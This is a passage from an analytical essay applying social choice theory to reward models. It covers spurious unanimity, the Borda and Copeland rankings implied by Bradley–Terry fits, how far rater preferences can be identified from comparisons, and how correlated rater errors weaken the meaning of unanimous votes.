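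### Why an impartial observer can't respect every agreement

In the worked case, an observer who treats both people equally finds a tie, but the Pareto principle demands a preference for $a$. If the observer gives $E$ probability $p$ and assigns the outcomes values $u$, then $a$ beats $b$ by

$$(2p-1)\,\bigl(u(c)-u(c')\bigr).$$

This is positive only if both factors are positive or both are negative. The observer must either think $E$ likely and prefer $c$, as person 1 does, or think $E$ unlikely and prefer $c'$, as person 2 does. The observer can't compromise between their positions, or combine one person's belief with the other's value.

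Mongin proved a general version of this result in 1995. He required the observer to be rational in Savage's sense, with one set of probabilities and one set of values, and to obey the Pareto principle. When people differ in both beliefs and values, and some technical conditions hold, an observer who obeys the weak principle must copy one person's beliefs or one person's values, and no observer can obey the strong principle. The proof rules out compromise by applying the principle to both a genuine agreement and a spurious one.

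Most economists who discuss the theorem would rather give up the Pareto principle than the observer's rationality. Relaxing the rationality requirement doesn't help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility for a much more general class of preferences, including ones that let society respond flexibly to people's beliefs.

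A reward model avoids the contradiction only because it scores replies directly and doesn't have to separate what will happen from how good it would be. It can rank $a$ above $b$ whenever everybody does. However, nobody can tell from the score which beliefs and values produced it. Unless the training data include prompts that state the relevant facts, developers can't work out how the ranking should change when the facts change.

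### Narrower versions of the principle

Mongin considered restricting the principle to cases where people agree on both the probabilities of the relevant events and the ranking of the outcomes. Under this restriction, the proof of the impossibility theorem no longer works, and an observer can satisfy both requirements without copying anyone.

Gilboa and colleagues restrict it less, requiring people to assign the same probabilities to everything the options depend on but allowing their tastes to differ. They proved that society satisfies this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of individual values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition applies only where beliefs agree, yet it determines how to combine beliefs that differ. The theorem leaves the weights open. *Belief-Averaging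 and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) adds further conditions, including equal treatment of everyone, that leave only one rule, which averages people's beliefs, puts each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds those values up. This rule produced the tie in the worked case.

A third proposal, by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, lets beliefs differ as long as some single belief, if everyone held it, would lead them all to the same choice. They reason that people may trade on different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade on incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. The duellists' agreement fails this test because two men can't each have more than five chances in six of killing the other.

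The two groups of raters with opposite beliefs about the cancer patient's prognosis might pass it. Suppose each rater thinks a gentle reply does three units of good if the prognosis is what they expect and one unit of harm if it isn't. If they all came to think the two prognoses were equally likely, they would still choose the gentler reply. Their agreement would then be a reasonable guide, but only for patients whose prognosis nobody knows.

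People who agree on the facts can still have conflicting reasons. In Mongin's second version of the bridge, everyone knows that it will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the end of the old ways and dislike the comfort, because they fear that the poor, once better off, will demand more political say. The "sentimentalists" welcome the comfort and would mourn the old ways. Each group cares more about the consequence it likes, so both want the bridge. The 2004 condition respects this agreement, since nothing is uncertain. Mongin rejects it because the observer has to decide whether each consequence is good, and the two groups give opposite answers.

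His verdict is harder to accept here than in the first version, because nobody has made a mistake, no new fact would change anyone's mind, and the bridge still wins if the observer adds up everybody's values. The result looks like an ordinary compromise, but it holds only while the two consequences come together. If each group could have only the part it wanted, they would choose differently. Replies also combine features, so half the raters might like a reply for its jokes and put up with its warnings, while the other half do the reverse. A reward model that rewards both features will favour replies with more of each, possibly until neither half can stand them.

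### The urn

People who agree on both beliefs and values can still be wrong together in a way an observer could foresee. Mongin shows this with an urn of black and white balls in which, say, one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each sees only their own ball, and the observer sees neither. All three know how the experiment works. The observer then asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two.

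Someone who draws a white ball infers that the other person probably drew a black one. That would make the number of white balls one, so they give "even" a probability of only 0.1. Someone who draws a black ball gives it 0.9. If both people report that "even" is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. An observer who averaged their answers would get 0.1, when the right answer is 1.

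Mongin uses this to criticize his own repair. Suppose both people can win the same prize by betting correctly. They agree on the probabilities and want the same thing, so his restricted principle requires the observer to bet as they do, but the observer should bet against them. The 2004 condition also fails, since both people give the event the same probability.

The example depends on the two people not talking. If each heard the other's answer, they would both realise there were two white balls and change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the 2004 condition can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everybody would drop after pooling their information. It adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information for them.

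Raters usually work alone, so something similar could happen to them. Suppose a pharmacist notices that a detailed reply gives a slightly outdated dose, and a nurse notices that the same reply leaves out a drug interaction. Each finds the one error tolerable and prefers the reply to a vaguer one. If they told each other what they had noticed, both might reject it. The observer in the urn example can work out what each person saw, but developers can't identify the two errors from two identical votes without the raters' comments.

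How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. If their role is to provide evidence, developers should want the conclusion that the combined evidence supports. If they have the authority to decide, they may be entitled to decide based on what each of them knows individually, though most legislatures debate before they vote. This problem doesn't arise when all the raters know the same things, although they can still share the same errors.

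### Shared tastes and withheld judgements

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proposed a different restriction in 2016. Under their common-taste Pareto principle, society must follow a unanimous choice if people rank all the relevant outcomes the same way, even if their beliefs differ. The principle excludes the worked case, where the two people want opposite outcomes, but not the urn case, where both want the same prize.

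Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, extend the principle to people who may be undecided between options. In their model, each person considers a range of probabilities plausible, and judges one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. They ask what society should do when nobody is willing to make that judgement.

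In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 0.2, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. But the average of their payoffs from the reform is −20 in either state. Their agreement is spurious even though they have identical beliefs, because each relies on a different part of the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that respects every agreement of this kind can almost never take more than one person's tastes into account.

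They therefore respect a shared reluctance only when tastes are also shared. Suppose the reform would give both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it breaks even when the probability of A is 0.7. Ann thinks that probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither would call the reform at least as good as the status quo, so society shouldn't either. The 2016 principle on its own would allow society to adopt 0.8 as its only probability and back the reform. The new condition rules this out by requiring society to keep some weighted average for each combination of probabilities that people find plausible. Developers who make raters choose one of two replies don't record this kind of hesitation.

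Kurata and Nakamura also discuss a condition from Billot and Qu (2021), which an agreement satisfies if each person would make the same choice using anyone else's beliefs. The worked case fails because person 1, using person 2's probability, would rate $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.8. The condition allows small differences in taste as long as the agreement doesn't come from two disagreements that cancel out. Researchers could test whether raters meet it by telling each half of a pool what the other half expects to happen and asking them to choose again as if that were true.

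### Fundamental preferences

Some economists have hoped to show that people's preferences are the same underneath. Serge-Christophe Kolm reasoned that if two people's preferences differ, something about them must cause the difference, and that including this cause among the things they rank should make the difference disappear. He called what remains a "fundamental preference". John Harsanyi argued similarly and hoped to use such preferences to compare one person's well-being with another's. People would rank combinations of the conditions of a life and the character of the person living it. Someone who dislikes wine could then agree with a wine lover that a full cellar is worth more to a person who enjoys wine.

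Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, thinks this rests on a confusion. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort, $c$, and excitement, $e$, depend on age, $t$:

$$U = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e.$$

Even if this formula held for everybody, a 20-year-old would prefer 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement to 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement, and a 70-year-old would have the opposite preference. The formula gives a separate ranking for each age, so there is no single ranking that everyone shares.

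Age causes the preferences in this example, but the formula also contains no information about whether people would rather be old. When there is more comfort than excitement, $U$ rises with age. Multiplying the formula by $100/t$ leaves every person's choices between comfort and excitement unchanged, yet the result falls with age as long as $e$ is greater than 1.

Broome makes the same point about his own life. He would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He accepts that as a financial adviser he wouldn't value knowledge in the same way. But he has to compare the two lives using the values he has now, and thinking about what caused those values doesn't free him from them. He expects a financial adviser, using her own values, to reach the opposite conclusion.

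He separates this from the claim that rational and well-informed people would rank such packages alike, which is similar to Michael Smith's view that fully rational people would converge. Broome finds that claim implausible too. He thinks lives contain different kinds of goods, and that no objective scale determines how much of one is worth a given amount of another. The financial adviser needn't be irrational or ignorant to care more about living well than about adding to knowledge.

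The same confusion could arise with a reward model that takes each rater's age and country as inputs. Such a model might predict everyone's choices with a single function, but that wouldn't show that everyone wants the same replies. Broome's argument allows that people may share basic desires, but it shows that nobody can establish this by listing the causes of people's differences and adding those causes to the options.

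People who make different choices can still agree about what suits different circumstances. A patient who wants time and a physician who wants numbers may both prefer that an assistant give patients time and physicians numbers. Knowing that their circumstances explain their different choices isn't enough to tell whether they agree, so researchers would have to ask both of them about both cases.

### Raters who back the same refusal

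None of these economists wrote about reward models, and no published work seems to apply spurious unanimity to them. The application below is therefore an inference from the economists' results.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help leaking an employer's documents to a newspaper, and every rater prefers the reply that refuses. Half of the raters want the leak to succeed. They think the assistant's advice would probably get the user caught, and that a refusal would send the user to a lawyer or an experienced journalist. The other half want the leak to fail, and they prefer the refusal because they think the advice would probably work. Let $E$ be the event that the advice would backfire, $c$ a successful leak, $c'$ a failed one, $a$ the act of refusing and $b$ the act of helping. With the numbers from the worked case, every rater assigns an expected utility of 0.8 to refusing and 0.2 to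 helping.

A reward model trained on these votes would score the refusal highly, just as it would if every rater had objected to leaks. The difference would matter if a later assistant gave expert advice, because half of the raters would then want it to help, but the reward model would still score refusing higher. Developers could look for this split in advance by adding prompts that state the facts clearly, such as one where a lawyer has already approved the plan and the user only needs help with the covering letter. They could also ask raters separately how likely the advice is to work and whether they want the leak to succeed.

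Finding such a split wouldn't show that the assistant should help. Developers may have their own reasons to refuse, such as the law on confidential documents, but then they are relying on their own judgement rather than the raters' agreement. If the raters have authority to decide, their vote counts for more. Legislators often pass a bill for different reasons, and Mongin thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for democratic decisions but not a fatal one.

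Having raters agree on a procedure instead might not avoid the problem. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters want a constitutional amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win.

There is also a case for respecting agreements like these. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different beliefs who may build a machine together. For the machine to be Pareto optimal as the players themselves judge it, it has to judge each player's interests by that player's own beliefs and, over time, give more weight to the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If the two people in the worked case started with equal weight and the machine then observed that $E$ had happened, person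 1 would end up with four times the weight of person 2. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares this to settling a bet. Under the no-betting condition, an impartial observer should not endorse such a bet, but Critch asks what the players themselves would accept.

Under this kind of arrangement, both halves of the rater pool could accept the refusal for now, and later evidence about whether the advice works would decide whose wishes the assistant followed. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because developers record which reply each rater chose but not what the rater expected to happen.

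## Formal results on what pooled comparisons can reveal

A record of choices doesn't show what raters expected to happen, how strongly they preferred one reply, whether they would pick it again, or whether they had any preference before being asked for one. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely which of these things developers can recover from pooled comparisons, and which they can't, however many they collect.

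### What the standard fit does

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each reply $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another reply $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Developers find the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a set of scores fits the recorded choices. Each comparison in which $y^+$ beat $y^-$ adds

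$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\bigr)$$

to the loss. This is close to zero if the winner scores far above the loser, and it keeps growing the further the winner's score falls below.

The formula suits raters who share one set of scores and differ only through random error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that if several groups each follow the formula with their own scores, no single set of scores will in general reproduce their pooled choices. Developers fit the model to mixed pools anyway, so it matters what the fit produces when the model is wrong.

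A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies exactly by Borda score, as an eighteenth-century voting rule does, provided that comparisons are unlimited and each reply's fitted score can take any value. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

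The proof is short. Let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw the replies they compare. When the score of $y$ rises slightly, the average loss $L$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\bigr].$$

At the best-fitting scores $r^{\star}$ this rate is zero for every reply, which means that

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[P(y\succ z)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[\sigma(r^{\star}(y)-r^{\star}(z))\bigr].$$

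The right-hand side increases with $r^{\star}(y)$, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. The fitted model must therefore match each reply's average win rate, but it can mispredict any particular contest.

An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine preferences. The rule has consequences that few of them would have chosen.

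### The result depends on which replies were compared

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Reply C is a copy of B with a typo, so everyone ranks it just below B. If developers compare only A and B, A wins with 60 per cent. If they add C, B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its Borda score is 0.7. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its score is 0.6. B now ranks first, although no rater's preference between A and B has changed. The fitted reward model scores B about 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when 60 per cent actually prefer A.

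The 60 per cent could return A to first place by lying. If they claimed to prefer the version with the typo, B's Borda score would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise only to 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters who see a few comparisons each would struggle to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might succeed.

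If developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison, the fit instead ranks replies by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each reply wins. A beats both B and C, so it stays first, but the size of each majority no longer affects the ranking. Majorities can also form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent those majorities, and the replies tie under both rules.

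Near-copies are common because developers usually get candidate replies from a language model, which tends to give the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions of an answer then reflects how developers sampled and filtered the replies as much as what people prefer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed correcting for near-copies by weighting each reply by the share of possible replies that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies together then get roughly the weight of one reply. They proved that, with this weighting, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores, provided that raters' preferences change gradually as replies change.

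The typo breaks that condition, because a tiny change to the reply affects every rater's judgment. If A has half the weight, and B and C have a quarter each, B still comes first, with a weighted score of 0.575 against 0.55 for A (counting a reply's comparison with itself as a tie). The remedy works best when raters are nearly indifferent between the copies, and it requires someone to decide how to measure the distance between two replies.

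Sampling can change the order of the replies even when none of them are near-copies. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three replies and two equally large groups of raters, who value the replies as follows.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If developers draw replies 1 and 2 equally often and reply 3 only 2 per cent of the time, reply 2 has a higher Borda score than reply 1. If they draw reply 3 4 per cent of the time instead, reply 1 has the higher score, because it does better against reply 3 than reply 2 does and more of the comparisons now involve reply 3. Collecting more data doesn't help, since the example already assumes unlimited data.

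The margins in this example are tiny, but Shirali and colleagues found something similar in real data from a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four answers, then calculated the Borda ranking. None of the three groups favoured the top-ranked answer most. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers was enough to put a different answer at the top.

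The Borda rule's tendency to favour answers that nobody ranks first has an advantage. Halpern and colleagues describe a high Borda score as a sign of broad acceptability, since a reply earns it by doing reasonably well against every alternative. A polarising reply loses too many comparisons to score well. But the agreement behind a high score can be very slight. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third mildly prefer medium ones. The medium summary ranks first because it beats each of the others with 50.3 per cent of the votes, even though raters would be better off on average with either extreme.

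### When even unanimity gets lost

If every rater prefers one reply to another, the unconstrained fit at least ranks those two correctly. The preferred reply also does at least as well as the other against any third reply, so its Borda score is higher. In practice, though, a reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same weights for every reply, rather than fitting a separate score for each one.

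That is enough to break the guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others (2024) about reward models that add up fixed features with adjustable weights. For a very wide class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there are cases where every rater prefers one reply and the fitted model scores the other higher. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model can detect only length and raters usually prefer longer replies. The model will learn that longer is better and score a 110-word reply with an error above a 100-word reply without one, even if nobody in the pool agrees. Real models can detect far more than length, but a unanimous preference may still rest on a feature that matters little in the rest of the data. The fitted model then gets that preference wrong because doing so lets it match the other comparisons better.

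The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and it assumes that the features are fixed and developers train only the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended it to richer models. The result complicates the search for essential agreement, because even the most complete agreement in the data can disappear before the reward model scores any new replies.

### What one label per rater hides

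Suppose now that the data contain many comparisons between two replies, A and B, and that 70 per cent of the labels favour A. Every rater might lean mildly towards A and choose it with probability 0.7. Or 70 per cent of raters might always choose A, while the other 30 per cent always choose B. Developers would probably want to treat these pools differently, because the labels favouring B are noise in the first pool, but in the second they come from people who would be unhappy with A every time.

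If each rater gives one label, the two pools produce identical data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no statistical test can tell such pools apart. They describe a pool with three numbers. The first, $\mu$, is the average lean, meaning the share of labels for A minus the share for B, which is 0.4 here. The second, $\tau$, is the variance of that lean from rater to rater, so it measures how much of the disagreement is persistent. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that come from people who had no preference at that moment and picked a side only because the form required it. Single labels fix $\mu$ and leave the other two free within the limits

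$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

For a 70 per cent majority, between 0 and 60 per cent of the answers could therefore be guesses. The table compares three of the pools that fit the data.

| Pool | Two raters agree | One rater repeats her choice | Answers without a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 58% | 58% | none |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 58% | 100% | none |
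| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and guess | 58% | 70% | 60% |

In the third pool nobody prefers B and the votes for it are random, so a developer who gave 30 per cent of users reply B out of respect for the minority would not be serving a real preference.

A second label from the same rater separates these pools. In the first, she repeats her choice 58 per cent of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and in the second she always does. The general rule follows in a few lines. Write her two answers as $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, each +1 for A and −1 for B. If her own average lean is $m$ and the two answers are otherwise independent, their product averages $m^2$. Averaging over all raters and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves exactly the variance of $m$:

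$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2 .$$

An equivalent recipe is to take how often two different raters disagree, subtract how often one rater disagrees with herself, and double the result.

Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal whether a rater is guessing. If every rater in the first pool had no preference 60 per cent of the time and favoured A otherwise, each would still choose A with probability 0.7 and give the same answer twice 58 per cent of the time. To find $\alpha$, developers have to let people say they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated comparisons and a "no preference" option are both necessary in their set-up, and that together they determine all three numbers.

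It is hard to ensure that the two answers are independent. A rater who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it, and a pool of raters with weak preferences would then look like two fixed camps. Habit can have the same effect. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference pick each side equally often, but someone who always clicks on the left-hand reply when she doesn't care will give the same answer both times unless the developers swap the order. They tested the method only on simulated data built to match the theory, with 512 single labels for each comparison and up to 64 repeated pairs. Public datasets have far less data per comparison; MultiPref, for example, has four labels for each.

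Developers can still learn from a few repeated comparisons, because the method also works on averages. Suppose that across a dataset two different raters disagree on 35 per cent of comparisons, and that a rater contradicts herself on 20 per cent. Persistent differences between raters then account for the remaining 15 points. This shows whether division is a large part of the problem, though not which comparisons divide people. Annotation studies have measured self-contradiction often enough to make the calculation worth doing.

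If raters still differ when comparisons are repeated, that doesn't show that the difference comes from values, since raters who read "helpful" in different ways are consistent too. Repeating comparisons can expose agreement that comes from chance, but not agreement that comes from a habit all the raters share, such as preferring longer replies.

### Groups the data don't identify

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, the date, or the instructions. For example, a public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and a model trained on the mixture doesn't receive a label for which is which. In their formal model, each reply has a value that depends on the hidden context, and the rater picks the reply with the higher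 value. Their version of the Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs, and a score for each reply that can be set independently of the others, with a small penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit.

Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families, but 80 per cent of its users come from high-income families and would rather read something else. Comparisons will therefore favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20. Suppose that reading about it lowers a richer student's utility by 1 unit and raises a poorer student's by 10. The average effect is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ units, so the assistant should mention the grant. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and the assistant should leave it out. The comparisons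 would be 80 to 20 in both cases, so no one could tell from them which case is real.

If raters gave each reply a number instead, fitting the numbers by least squares, the standard method, would recover the average. That works only if raters use the scale in the same way, which is a large assumption.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank replies by their average score across raters when labels are anonymous and raters belong to two or more groups. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry formula, or any other continuous one, with its own scores. Random error in people's choices doesn't help enough to make the ranking reliable, even if people who care more make fewer mistakes.

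One of their proofs dilutes a pool of raters with indifferent people. If we multiply all the original raters' scores by 100, then add people who are indifferent between all the replies until the original raters make up only one in 100, the average scores don't change. But 99 per cent of the labels are now random, and the original raters can't make up for it, because a person who cares a hundred times as much still casts one vote. As the multiplier and the share of indifferent people grow together, the data look more and more random, whichever reply had the best average to begin with. A method that always found the best reply would therefore have to give different answers on practically the same data.

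Halpern and colleagues report worst-case bounds by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) on how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. The bounds assume that each rater values each reply between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with some sharpness $\eta$. When $\eta$ is large, raters nearly always pick the reply they value more, even if the difference is small. In the worst case, the Borda winner's average value is lower than the best reply's by a factor of roughly $\eta$ or more. Any other method that uses one comparison per rater can lose a factor of about $\eta/2$. The possible loss grows with $\eta$ because comparisons show less about how much raters care when raters choose more reliably.

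### Knowing which labels came from the same person

Developers can partly correct the bias that comes from treating all raters as alike if they know which labels came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. To do this, Shirali and colleagues estimate how much raters differ on a given comparison. They train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same rater to predict how often a rater will make both choices, then enter the same comparison as both members of the pair. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, so raters' memory of earlier answers is less of a problem, but the estimate is accurate only if the model's predictions are.

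A stronger result needs a label from every group on every comparison. Suppose one group's score for reply 2 is higher than its score for reply 1 by 2 units, and another group's is lower by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group's representative chooses reply 2 with probability 0.88, and the second group's with probability 0.27. Both choose reply 2 in 23.7 per cent of cases, and both choose reply 1 in 8.7 per cent. The ratio is 2.72, which is $e^{1}$, and 1 is the sum of the two differences. In general, when all groups agree, the odds in favour of reply 2 are

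$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_u \bigl[r_u(y_2)-r_u(y_1)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $r_u$ is the score that group $u$ gives. Cases of complete agreement are therefore enough to recover the average. Shirali and colleagues also prove a converse for methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If there are more than three groups, all equally large, any such method that finds the right answer must throw away every comparison on which the groups disagreed.

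The unanimous cases in the example come largely from error, which undermines the apparent mathematical argument for trusting unanimity. The second group prefers reply 1, and its representative votes for reply 2 only because she picks the reply she values less 27 per cent of the time. When both representatives choose reply 1, the first group's representative has made the mistake. Without such mistakes, the two groups would never agree and the method would have no data. The method also uses how consistently people choose to estimate how much they care, so a careless rater counts for less than a careful one with the same feelings. With many groups, complete agreement becomes rare and most comparisons go unused. Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this waste but requires considerable training and storage.

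### Asking about three replies at once

Comparisons between two replies can also fail to show whether a pool contains camps. Suppose that in one pool half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second pool, all six possible orders are equally common. Every two-way comparison splits 50 to 50 in both pools. Asking raters to pick their favourite of the three would distinguish the pools, because nobody in the first would choose B and a third of the second would. Collecting two comparisons from each rater would also distinguish them, because everyone who prefers A to B in the first pool also prefers B to C, compared with only a third of those who do in the second.

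*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows, according to Saravanan and colleagues, that two-way comparisons aren't enough to identify the hidden types of rater in its setting, but three-way comparisons or rankings can be. Halpern and colleagues describe the setting this way: a rater's score for a reply is a weighted sum of known features, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under further conditions, which Halpern and colleagues call mild, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of types. They also report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others (2026) that, in a related model, asking raters for the best of three replies reveals essentially everything, again under conditions on the model's structure.

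If developers knew the distribution of types, they could pursue goals other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who wants broad approval would choose the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to make that choice, because indifferent raters and two equal, strongly opposed camps both produce an even split.

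These results are about types, and a type is only a set of weights that predicts choices. If the model recovers a single type, everyone in the pool responds to the features of a reply in the same way, but they could all be responding to length. The features also have to include whatever raters are responding to. No published result of this kind seems to recover raters' reasons. Mongin's worked case shows why that would be hard, because two people with opposite beliefs and opposite wishes can rank a pair of acts identically.

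### Why numbers don't cure a shared error

Adding raters reduces error only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose developers use a pool to estimate what a wider population prefers, and any two raters in the pool have a correlation of $\rho$ in their answers because they share an employer, a country or a set of instructions. Then $n$ raters carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

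independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 raters are worth about 5, 100 are worth about 9, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. No pool of this kind can ever be worth more than 10. For a 70 per cent majority among 1,000 independent raters, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With the correlation it is about 15 points, so the true figure in the wider population could quite easily be under half.

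The problem is just as serious when raters are judging a matter of fact. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely than not to be right, and err independently, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Franz Dietrich and Christian List, 2004) changes one assumption: the jurors all see the same body of evidence, which may be misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict then approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and goes no higher. Raters who read the same two replies are in a similar position. If one reply cites a convincing study that doesn't exist, and nobody has time to check, a thousand raters will be no better at noticing than ten. Discussion could have corrected the error in Mongin's urn, where each person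 had seen a different ball, but it won't help raters who have all seen the same thing.

A possible shared error also changes what unanimity means. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better reply, and each rater independently picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. But in 1 per cent of comparisons some shared cue, such as length or a confident tone, makes everyone choose A whether or not it is better. If $n$ raters all choose A, the probability that A really is better is

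$$\frac{0.01+0.99\times0.8^{n}}{0.02+0.99\,(0.8^{n}+0.2^{n})}.$$

The probability that A is better is about 0.97 after 3 unanimous votes, 0.92 after 10 and 0.68 after 20. It peaks at 4 votes and then falls towards one half. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right only about 1.2 per cent of the time. That is hardly more likely than the cue, so a unanimous vote of 20 makes the two explanations nearly equally likely. A vote of 19 to 1 would be much better evidence for A, because in this model the cue always produces a unanimous vote.

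Real cues don't determine every rater's choice, but the effect persists when the cue is slightly weaker. If the cue makes each rater choose A with probability 0.95 instead of 1, the probability that A is better is about 0.81 after a vote of 20 to 0, 0.94 after 19 to 1, and above 0.99 after 16 to 4.

Lachlan Gunn and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too Good to Be True*, using examples from criminal evidence, archaeology and cryptography. They found that even very small rates of systematic failure make high confidence surprisingly hard to reach. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a unanimous court couldn't convict someone of a capital crime.

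The calculation applies only when the comparison has a right answer that raters could miss. If they are only reporting which tone they like, a vote of 20 out of 20 isn't suspicious, because it may simply mean that people like that tone. How quickly confidence falls also depends on how often raters would disagree without a cue. If each rater were right 99 per cent of the time, all 20 would agree on the better reply in about 82 per cent of comparisons, and a unanimous vote would leave little doubt.

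Changing the replies can rule out a shared cue, but collecting more votes of the same kind can't, and neither can asking the same raters again, since the cue would still influence them. Suppose developers suspect that length is the cue, so they trim both replies to the same number of words and show them to ten new raters. If length was the only cue to worry about, ten unanimous votes for A would now favour A by about a million to one.

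## Annotation studies that repeat, reword or widen the question

Researchers can expose accidental agreement by asking the same raters again, rewording the question, or letting raters accept more than one reply. Several groups have tried these methods on the kind of judgements used to train reward models and found a good deal of instability, although some of their headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

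### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier answers on several issues hardly predicted their later ones. Many of them seemed to have no opinion, so their answers were probably non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. A rater who must choose between two replies cannot give that answer.

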